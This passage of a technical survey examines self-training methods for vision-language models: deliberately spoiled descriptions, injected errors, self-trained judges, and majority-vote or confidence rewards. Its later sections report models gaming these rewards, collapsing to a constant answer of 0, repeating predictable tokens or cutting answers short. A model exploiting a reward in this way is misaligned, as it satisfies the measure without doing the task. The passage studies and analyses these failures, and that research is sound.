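In the last example, a judge built from the same model gave a fairly high score to a wrong area. A model doesn't need a judge if it produces two answers in a way that already determines which is better. Suppose it describes a photograph, then changes "green banana" to "red banana" in a copy of the description. The copy is almost certainly worse, and the model didn't need to look at the picture to make the change. Adding an error is easier than detecting one, so these labels could be more reliable than the model's own grades.

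### A careful prompt against a misleading one

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, built a method called STIC on this idea. It starts from 6,000 unlabelled photographs and LLaVA-v1.6, a VLM with seven billion parameters. To get the preferred description, STIC gives the model a long prompt that goes through the picture step by step:

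- name the main people, animals and objects and what they are doing;
- say whether the scene is indoors or outdoors and what kind of place it is;
- describe the mood and whatever creates it, such as lighting or expressions;
- describe the main colours and the composition;
- point out details that bear on the meaning and, where it makes sense, interpret the image.

The model writes the rejected description in one of two ways, chosen at random. Half the time it receives one of eight prompts that encourage it to invent details, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." One of the eight asks for weather or animals that could plausibly appear and adds "Make the description affirmative", so that the invented details read as facts. The rest of the time the model receives an ordinary prompt and an image with lowered resolution or shifted colours. In one example,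 it describes a skier's blue and yellow jacket as purple.

Training pairs both descriptions with a neutral request, such as "Explain what is depicted in the photograph," instead of the prompts that produced them. This makes the invented waiter an error, whereas it would be a good response to a prompt that asks for invention.

The loss is the DPO loss plus $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, with $\alpha = 1/1024$. DPO alone can let the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ fall, so the added term rewards that answer directly. For a description with a log probability of −200, the added term is about 0.2, compared with a DPO loss of 0.69 at the start of training.

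In a second stage, STIC reuses 5,000 examples from LLaVA's earlier training data. It puts the model's own description before each question and trains on the dataset's original answer. The method therefore needs some outside answers. GPT-4 also drafted both the good and the bad prompts.

The average over seven benchmarks rose from 54.7% to 58.7%. About one point of this comes from letting the trained model describe the image before it answers. The same habit cost the untrained model 2.3 points. Deng and colleagues also ran the first stage without the rejected descriptions:

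| Benchmark | Before training | Preferred descriptions only | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 68.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 60.3 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 77.3 | 76.7 | 79.2 |

The spoiled answers add 1.5 to 3.5 points. On TextVQA, most of STIC's gain remains without them, so much of that gain comes from imitating careful descriptions and from the second stage.

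To check that the prompts differ in quality, the researchers had the untrained model describe each image and then answer questions with its description in view. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 60.9% after the careful prompt and 40.7% after the misleading ones. The ranking is right on average, but individual pairs can be wrong. In one published example, a child is blowing out the candles on a birthday cake. The low-resolution description mentions a person, likely a child, looking at a cake with candles in an indoor setting. All of this is true, so the pair teaches the model to add detail, not to be more accurate. None of the seven benchmarks measures how often descriptions include invented objects, which is the harm a preference for detail would cause.

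### Errors injected into a reference answer

POVID, from Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, gets its preferred answers from outside the model. It takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data, treats the dataset's answers as correct, and has GPT-4V write a spoiled version of each. For captions, the prompt asks GPT-4V to keep the general meaning and suggests three kinds of error:

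- objects that often appear in such a scene but are missing from this one;
- wrong counts, or wrong relations between things;
- wrong attributes, such as colour.

One photograph shows two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. In the spoiled caption, the men have fishing poles and both are watching the television. Fishing poles are a good choice because they are plausible in a boat under the language prior, and can be ruled out only by looking at the picture.

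For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V adds errors to the reasons and changes the conclusion only if the errors require it. Some rejected answers therefore have a correct conclusion but false premises, and checking only the final answer would miss these errors.

POVID also provokes errors from the model in training by adding noise to the image:

$$x(k) = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\; x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\xi}_k}\;\epsilon$$

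Here $x$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. With moderate noise, the model relies on which words usually appear together. For example, after "there are a knife and", "fork" becomes more likely than "plate", although the picture shows a plate. With too much noise, the model starts to write about pixels.

POVID builds the rejected answer one token at a time. At each position, it picks the model's most likely token given the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred answer. The two answers are therefore similar and differ mostly where the noise changes the prediction. POVID does this during training, so the errors reflect the model's current behavior.

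With LLaVA-1.5-7B, injected errors alone lowered sentence-level CHAIR, the share of descriptions with an invented object, from 66.8 to 39.6. Noisy images alone lowered it to 50.4, and combining the two lowered it to 31.8. The starting value is far above the 48.8 reported for the same model in the CSR experiments, so the reductions in the two papers are hard to compare.

Zhou and colleagues chose reference answers because both of a model's own answers may be wrong, and ranking two wrong answers does not identify the right one. Their method, POVID, therefore depends on GPT-4V for the errors and on GPT-4 for many of the reference answers. It is not clear that this dependence improves results much. With LLaVA-1.5, Deng and colleagues report scores of 69.5 for STIC and 68.8 for POVID on ScienceQA, and 68.9 and 68.7 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, though STIC's scores include its second stage, which also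 trains on reference answers.

### Reasoning sorted by known answers

Where a question has a gold answer, a model can make pairs without spoiling anything. It samples several solutions, and the gold answer sorts them into right and wrong. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*, do this in a method called R3V. It extends STaR, which trains only on the right solutions, by giving the wrong ones a use as well. The loss has three parts:

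$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid y^-, x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid C, x)$$

The input $x$ is again the image with the question, $y^+$ is a solution that reaches the gold answer $a$, and $y^-$ is one that does not. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second term, self-refine, trains the model to turn a wrong solution into a right one. The last term, self-select, trains the model to give the correct answer when shown a set $C$ of three solutions, at least one of which is right.

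Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on a small set of solutions written by GPT-4o gave an average of 48.5% over six kinds of task. STaR then raised this to 59.3% and R3V to 64.4%. The GPT-4o solutions aren't essential, since the newer Qwen2-VL's accuracy on a set of geometry problems rose from 17.1% to 51.7% without them.

Adding DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions to STaR barely helped LLaVA-1.5, raising its average from 55.8% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues then read 100 solutions with correct answers from each task and found that the reasoning was fully correct in only 8% to 70% of them, depending on the task. For example, the model would misread a number in a chart and still reach the right answer. Because DPO trains on the whole text of a solution, pairs labeled by their answers can teach the model to prefer the worse reasoning.

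Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected solutions to exam and mathematics questions from models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sorted the solutions by whether they matched the gold answer, then had to discard 40% of the samples because experts found flaws in the reasoning behind a correct answer.

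Cheng and colleagues argue that R3V copes better because it doesn't encourage faulty solutions. This is true only of self-select, whose target is the answer alone. The other two terms still train the model to write $y^+$, including its flaws. In the ablation, the average fell by 3.6 points without self-select and by 1.9 without self-refine, which fits this reading.

### A judge trained on constructed pairs

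The methods so far use the pairs to train the model that answers. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, use them to train a judge, which could then grade answers to any question. They started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and 100,000 image prompts from a public collection, and ran four rounds of the following steps:

1. For open questions, such as captions and long explanations, the base model writes two answers. It leaves one alone and replaces one or two details in the other.
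2. For closed questions, with a number, a short phrase or a multiple-choice option as the answer, the base model samples 16 answers. If at least five agree, the most frequent answer becomes the preferred one and a randomly chosen different answer the rejected one.
3. The current judge compares the two answers in both orders, each time writing out its reasons before its verdict. Lin and colleagues keep what it wrote only if it picked the preferred answer both times.
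4. They fine-tune the judge to reproduce the reasons and verdicts they kept.

Under the editing prompt, the model must keep the text's length, structure, tone and style, and must not change the main subject's identity. Some versions also place the change near the beginning, middle or end. Accuracy is one of six criteria in the judge's prompt, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

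Judging each pair in both orders removes verdicts that depend on which answer came first. A judge that chose at random would pass this check 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would never pass. The untrained judge passed for 19% of the data, which suggests that position influenced it heavily. By the fourth round the share was 43%, so each round also had more data to train on.

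### What the scores mean

Lin and colleagues tested the judge on two sets of answer pairs with known labels. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs in six areas, and random guessing scores 50%. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built the second set, *VL-RewardBench*, which has 1,250 pairs. For its general and hallucination categories, they had four small VLMs judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels. Because of the filtering, small models tend to score well below 50% in these two categories. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, got 19.1% on hallucination.

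| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VL-RewardBench** | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| General | 0.297 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.425 | 0.503 |
| Hallucination | 0.304 | 0.362 | 0.529 | 0.426 | 0.514 |
| Reasoning | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.596 |
| **Multimodal RewardBench** | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| General | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.591 |
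| Knowledge | 0.506 | 0.532 | 0.506 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Reasoning | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.531 |
| Safety | 0.317 | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.329 |
| Visual question answering | 0.565 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.689 |

The rows in bold are plain averages of the categories below them. The paper's abstract gives 0.51 as the final VL-RewardBench score, but the average of the three categories is 0.538.

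Most of the judge's gain on VL-RewardBench comes from the two categories with selected pairs, where its score rose from about 0.30 to just over 0.50. Guessing at random on those pairs would have produced almost the same gain. Training evidently removed a bias that the judge shared with other small models, but it is much less clear whether the judge can now tell the better answer from the worse one in these categories. Its score of 0.503 on general questions is higher than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.434) and GPT-4o (0.491), two leading models of 2024, but all three scores are at or below chance.

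The starting score is also uncertain. Li and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 42.8%, which would reduce the gain from 15.5 points to 11. The scores are also unstable from round to round. The hallucination score fell by ten points in the third round and recovered by nine in the fourth. Lin and colleagues stopped training when scores on these same benchmarks levelled off, which favours ending on a round with good scores.

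The average on Multimodal RewardBench rose by four points with no such selection, which is the best evidence that the method improves a judge. About three fifths of that gain comes from visual question answering, where the majority-vote pairs most closely resemble the test.

### Safety and unfamiliar captions

The safety score rose only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.329, and stayed far below chance. Yasunaga and colleagues built the safety category from two sources. In 508 pairs, the prompt contains an image of a person and a question such as "Is this person rich or poor?", and the better answer is "unclear". In the other 500, the question is whether a meme is mean, and the better answer is the correct yes or no.

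A score of 0.317 suggests that the judge systematically preferred answers that commit to a guess. If it was right on half of the memes, it chose "unclear" in only about one pair in seven. The training pairs would not correct this because they include no cases where the best response is not to guess. Altered details teach the judge to prefer a right detail to a wrong one, and majority votes teach it to prefer the most common answer. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to their data, which they did not design to include biased or toxic answers.

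More surprisingly, the judge got worse at comparing some captions, although captions were among its main training material. The general category combines VisitBench, a set of varied instructions about images, with long captions for images from NoCaps. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on VisitBench but fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on NoCaps. The drop is about 24 of 402 pairs, so some of it may be chance.

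Lin and colleagues suggest that NoCaps images are more varied than those in training. The type of error may also matter, because a judge trained on planted errors may just be better at finding errors of that kind. The captions in this test come from six VLMs and contain mistakes those models made on their own. The judge improved on the hallucination category of VL-RewardBench, which draws partly on POVID's pairs, where GPT-4V planted the errors.

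### Why majority votes beat gold answers

For closed questions, the researchers also paired a sampled answer that matched the gold answer with one that did not. Judges trained on majority pairs did better than judges trained on these pairs, by 8.6% on average in VL-RewardBench's reasoning category and by 9.5% in visual question answering, even though the majority is sometimes wrong.

Part of the advantage of majority pairs over gold pairs comes from data volume. The judge agreed with majority labels more often, so more of its reasoning passed the filter in every round. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority data to the size of the gold data, the scores fell but remained above those from gold pairs. They don't quantify how much of the advantage comes from volume. Volume clearly isn't the only factor, because lowering the threshold from five matching answers to three produced more pairs but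 about the same final score.

To explain the rest, they propose that a judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In their example, one answer adds a zero when copying a long number from an image, and the other copies it correctly. The judge picks the correct copy because that answer also describes the font and layout, and never notices the extra zero. This can happen just as easily with majority pairs, so it doesn't explain the difference.

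A more likely reason is that the two procedures select different questions. The majority rule drops every question on which fewer than five of the 16 answers agree, but the gold procedure doesn't. Gold pairs therefore include questions that the model answers correctly only once or twice in 16 attempts. On those questions, the judge can rarely identify why the correct answer is better, and the verdicts that pass the filter are often due to luck or a superficial preference. Applying the same threshold to gold pairs would test this explanation. Without that comparison, the result supports training on questions the model can answer reasonably often, but it doesn't show that majority agreement is a better label than the correct answer.

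### When the unaltered answer is wrong

Constructed labels are correct only if the unaltered answer is better. This is fairly safe to assume when both answers come from the same text, even if that text contains errors. Changing a true detail makes the text worse, and changing a false one usually replaces one error with another.

Lin and colleagues, however, alter a separately written answer, which weakens the guarantee. If each of the two descriptions is equally likely to have zero, one or two errors before the edit, and the edit adds one more, the unaltered description would have fewer errors in six of the nine combinations, the same number in two, and more in one. About 11% of the labels would then be wrong and 22% arbitrary. The filter will catch some of these pairs, but only where the judge can already detect the errors.

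The edit can also fail to make the answer worse. The model is prompted to give "alternative details" or change the perspective on a feature, but the new version doesn't have to be false. If a street has both shops and houses, replacing "shops" with "houses" leaves the answer correct.

The preferred answer can be false even when the ranking is correct. If the unaltered description mentions a dog that isn't there, the judge may praise it for mentioning the dog, and that praise becomes training text. STIC has a similar weakness, because its extra loss term makes the whole preferred description more likely, including any invented details.

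### Recognising the edit instead of the error

A judge could also learn to spot the rejected answer from its wording. In STIC, one rejected description of a table with wine glasses includes the phrase "Just out of frame, you might imagine". The model can learn to avoid such phrases without learning anything about wine glasses. POVID's noisy-image answers may instead lack fluency, because the model chooses each token based on the preceding words of the preferred answer rather than the tokens it has already chosen.

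Lin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking for edits in the same style, but their example shows how hard that is. The original describes glass facades that reflect the afternoon sunlight on downtown skyscrapers. The altered version reads, "The brick facades absorb the evening moonlight." Most readers could pick out the altered text without seeing the photograph. The example also changes at least five details, although the prompts allow at most two.

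Checking the judge's choice in both orders doesn't help here, because a judge that always prefers the more natural or more detailed text will pass. In another example from Lin and colleagues, two descriptions disagree about whether a bus is red or blue. The first-round judge wrote that both were accurate and chose the red one for its detail. By the third round, it identified the colour as the error. In blind comparisons of 20 such examples, the later reasoning was preferred in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%, so the judge does seem to refer to the facts more often. Running it without the image would show how much it depends on the picture, but Lin and colleagues do not report that test.

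### The bootstrapping dilemma

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-GENRM*, raise a broader objection to judges trained on a model's own data. Training a strong VLM takes good data, which itself takes a strong VLM to produce, a problem they call the bootstrapping dilemma. They argue that a model that supervises itself will reinforce its existing biases, and that flawed rejected answers can also do harm because the model may pick up mistakes from them.

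Constructed pairs avoid part of the dilemma, since a model can insert an error that it could not have detected. The dilemma returns in the third step of Lin and colleagues' loop, which keeps only the pairs that the current judge already gets right, so errors that the judge cannot detect never enter its training data.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues rely on outside models. A weak VLM writes candidate bad answers, and object detectors, which are networks trained to locate objects in images, check them. If an answer mentions an object that the detectors did not find, it is kept as a bad answer. A stronger model judges whether each of the remaining answers is acceptable. If one is, a language model replaces it with a new bad answer, made by swapping two objects in the good answer. A VLM with 72 billion parameters then writes critiques of the answers, using the list of detected objects.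 After fine-tuning on these critiques, the judge writes its own for further rounds of training, which use only the critiques that score the good answer clearly higher than the bad one.

The ablation on VL-RewardBench shows which parts of this matter:

| Training data | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: reasoning | InternVL: hallucination | InternVL: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairs | 70.1 | 46.9 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
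| Pairs checked by detectors | 78.2 | 50.6 | 76.6 | 56.0 |
| With explanations of a given verdict | 60.4 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 58.8 |
| With critiques of errors | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.4 | 59.4 |

The detectors improved the Qwen judge's hallucination scores but not the InternVL judge's. Critiques gave both models their best overall scores, but a much larger model wrote them, so the remedy is largely distillation. Hallucination scores fell below those from plain pairs when the larger model's prompt included the verdict and asked for a justification, but rose when the prompt asked only for crucial and obvious errors.

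The later rounds, in which the Qwen judge trained on its own critiques, offer some support for the objection. Its hallucination score rose further, from 78.5 to 83.6, but its reasoning score fell from 62.3 to 57.9. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak reasoning on the detectors, which can confirm that a zebra is present but cannot check a calculation.

Even these much higher scores made little difference when the judge was used to choose answers. Picking the answer the final judge scored highest, from 16 sampled per question on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, improved results by an average of 0.9 points across three VLMs. Lin and colleagues tested their judge only on labelled pairs, so its effect on the answers of a model trained with it is unknown.

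## Agreement among sampled answers as the reward

The majority votes that Lin and colleagues used to train a judge can also reward the answering model directly, as in VisPlay. For $G$ sampled final answers $a_1, \dots, a_G$, the most frequent answer $\hat{y}$ and the reward $r_i$ of each sample are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{y}]$$

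The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards as if they came from a gold answer.

Suppose a photograph shows one mug next to its reflection. The model answers 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 when asked how many mugs there are. The majority answer, 2, becomes the pseudo-label, but the true count is 1.

| | "2" (three samples) | "1" (two samples) |
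|---|---|---|
| Reward from the vote | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage from the vote | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Reward from the gold answer | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage from the gold answer | −0.82 | +1.22 |

The vote rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49, which gives the advantages in the second row. Training on these advantages makes the wrong count more likely and the right one less likely. When the samples contain only two different answers, one of them right, a wrong vote flips the sign of every advantage.

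More samples would make this worse, because a larger vote is more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, which in this case is wrong. If the right count is 1 and the model answers 2 in 60% of its samples and 1 in the rest, a vote among five samples is right 32% of the time, and a vote among 64 is right only about 4% of the time.

The right answer wins the vote if it appears more often than any other answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. A model that is right in 30% of its samples can still produce a correct label if its errors are spread over many different answers. A language prior makes this less likely because it pulls many samples toward the same usual answer.

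### From text to diagrams

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applies the vote reward to text models. Unusually, the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. TTRL draws 64 samples per question for the vote and uses 32 of them for the update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average on three mathematics tests rose from 35.3% to 65.0%. A model trained with gold answers reached 62.0%, but the comparison favours voting because that model had trained on other questions.

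In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared votes and gold answers as training labels on the same test questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.2% before training, 51.6% after training on votes and 78.7% after training on gold answers. The last figure is only an upper limit, because that model had trained on the answers to its own test.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, extended majority voting to images with a method called MM-UPT. They took three sets of visual mathematics problems, hid the answers and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding agreement with the majority answer, updating the image encoder as well as the language model. They chose problems that were not especially hard, because a vote improves on a single answer only if the model is usually right. In their example, a model that answers a two-choice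 question correctly 70% of the time gets a correct majority from ten samples about 85% of the time.

The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks of visual mathematics, for each training set. The untrained model scored 49.5%.

| Training method | Gold answers | Geometry3K | GeoQA | MMR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with votes (MM-UPT) | No | 51.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO with gold answers | Yes | 53.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
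| Imitating answers that won the vote | No | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Self-judge with DPO | No | 51.2 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| STIC | No | 49.1 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

Using the vote as the reward worked as well as using gold answers on two of the three training sets and was two points worse on the third. It also did at least as well as the self-judge and STIC's deliberately spoiled descriptions, though STIC was designed for describing photographs, not solving geometry problems. Training the model to imitate the winning answers barely helped, even though those labels also came from votes. One likely reason is that GRPO, unlike imitation, lowers the probability of losing answers and takes a new vote as the model changes.

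These gains of 1.8 to 3.7 points are small enough to depend on training details. MM-UPT raised the MathVision score from 24.9% to between 26.2% and 27.3%, while rewarding agreement alone, as Wu and colleagues did, barely changed it for the same model. Wei and colleagues also trained three other VLMs on Geometry3K, and the models' average scores rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Voting worked about as well with questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated from the images as with human-written questions.

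By contrast, training on votes lowered the average score from 49.5% to 44.1% when the problems came from ThinkLite-11K, a set selected because the model rarely answers them correctly. Scores fell on all four benchmarks. These benchmarks all test mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about votes on ordinary photographs.

*TTRV* (2025) applies test-time training to VLMs and rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency, with an added term for the model's certainty. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for reducing dozens of samples to a single winner, and a graded reward keeps some of the information that a vote discards. But in the mug example, frequency alone would give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, which GRPO would turn into the same advantages as a vote, +0.82 and −1.22. A graded reward makes a difference only when at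 least three answers compete or when training does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Agreement and confidence

A model can also earn rewards for being confident. Both approaches assume that a model tends to be right when it is sure, but they measure sureness differently. A vote compares the final answers of several samples, whereas a confidence reward uses the probabilities of the tokens within one sample. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare the vote with four confidence rewards:

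| Reward | Formula for an answer of $T$ tokens | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | An answer that is likely as a whole |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Tokens that are likely on average |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Little uncertainty about each next token |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Predictions far from an even spread |

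Here $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token it generated. $H$ is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence.

Confidence rewards work for any text, including captions, while voting requires short final answers that a program can compare, such as a count or a multiple-choice letter. However, the wording that leads to the answer doesn't affect a vote, whereas confidence rewards can favour particular ways of writing. For example, the probability reward strongly favours short answers. If every token has probability 0.9, the reward is about 0.35 for a ten-token answer and 0.00003 for a hundred-token answer.

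### How votes lose touch with the truth

He and colleagues derive what repeated voting does to a single question. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Only the winning answer has a nonzero reward. If its share of the samples is $p$, the new share is

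$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$ for easy arithmetic, the wrong count of mugs would go from 60% of the samples to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Each real update makes only part of this change, but if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share, the share still tends to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, and neither proof requires the winning answer to be correct.

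In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long voting keeps working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per question, using a close relative of GRPO. On two sets of mathematics problems, voting roughly matched the best performance of training with gold answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The vote reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

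In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and by step 846 it answered 0 regardless of the problem. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

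The proofs don't predict this kind of collapse. They treat each question separately and assume that its initial winner stays ahead, but 0 was surely not the initial winner on every science question. For one answer to win on every question, training on some questions must change the answers to others. Once that happens, voting can't reverse the collapse, because all the sampled answers get the same reward and the model receives no training signal.

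He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different rewards and found three patterns of failure:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated slowly and kept more of their accuracy than the other rewards over one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** The probability reward led the model to cut its answers down.
- **Repetition.** Both entropy rewards led the model to repeat tokens that were easy to predict, which raises the average certainty without improving the answer.

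They also varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of samples and the mini-batch size (the number of questions per update). These settings affected how soon training collapsed, but nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The starting model matters too. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained on votes, only those specialised in mathematics improved reliably. Self-certainty failed in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, learned nothing useful from votes on mathematics, but its base version learned from them after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The base version improved further when the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text.

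### Delaying or avoiding the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several tests, so labelling 1% of the training data was enough to choose a good stopping point. They also tried training on only the third of the DAPO dataset where the model's samples agreed most, a selection that requires no gold answers. Training on this easier third delayed the collapse and performed as well as training with gold answers on the whole dataset.

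Small training sets also help prevent collapse. The model that He and colleagues trained stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. With few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one without changing its general behaviour much. This would explain why test-time training, which often uses only a few dozen questions, is more stable than training on a large collection.

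Other methods try to make the label itself more reliable:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes a vote on a reworded version of each question. The accuracy of its labels stayed stable in runs where ordinary voting declined sharply.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can overturn a popular but false one.
- *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the winning answer's share and how often the winner changes, in order to intervene when the correct answer is losing its majority.
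- Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions with very few distinct answers and use the model's confidence to weight the votes. Together these changes raised the three-test average for Qwen2.5-7B from 51.6% to 53.3%, still far below the 78.7% from gold answers.

Rewording a question may do little to correct errors that come from the image or from a language prior. A misleading reflection is still in the image whether the prompt is "How many mugs are there?" or "Count the mugs", and a model biased toward calling bananas yellow will probably keep that bias under any wording.

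### Why wrong votes can still point the right way

Training on wrong votes can still improve a model. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems for which almost every initial vote was wrong improved on two separate tests. Rahman and colleagues replaced gold answers with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the answers were wrong.

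Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would move the model's weights, and the update adds them together. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The wrong label for the mugs would therefore do little harm if the other questions in the batch trained the model to count more carefully.

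When a vote is correct, it gives exactly the same gradient as the gold answer. The two updates therefore differ only because of questions with a wrong vote, and Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\kappa$ is the part of the gold update that voting fails to deliver, and it works much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update and moves the model in a different direction. Their main proposition gives its length relative to the gold update, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp \rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}} \rVert$:

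$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

The batch has $B$ questions, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong vote. One question's misdirection has typical size $s_e$, and its gold gradient has typical size $s_g$. The coherence $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the gold gradients. A coherence of 0 means no shared direction.

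The result depends on how the sum of $B$ arrows grows with $B$. The sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$ if the arrows share a direction, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$ if they don't, because they partly cancel. The table shows $R_\perp$ when 30% of the votes are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value measured for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.08$) |
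|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Larger batches remove the misdirection only in the middle column. In the right-hand column it approaches a floor of 0.60, however large the batch.

### Gradients on five text models

To test the account, Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same sampled answers and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Even two gold updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and used the agreement between the two halves' gold updates as a benchmark. They then corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions, a correction that can push an estimate slightly above 1.

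| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine, vote and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were no more coherent than the gradients from a random reward.

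Wilson and colleagues also tested whether it matters that reward errors follow a common rule, apart from how many there are. They reversed some of the gold rewards on answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they reversed about 20% at random, the corrected cosine stayed at 1.01. When they reversed the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, it dropped to 0.29. Reversing 31% by this rule gave a cosine of −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

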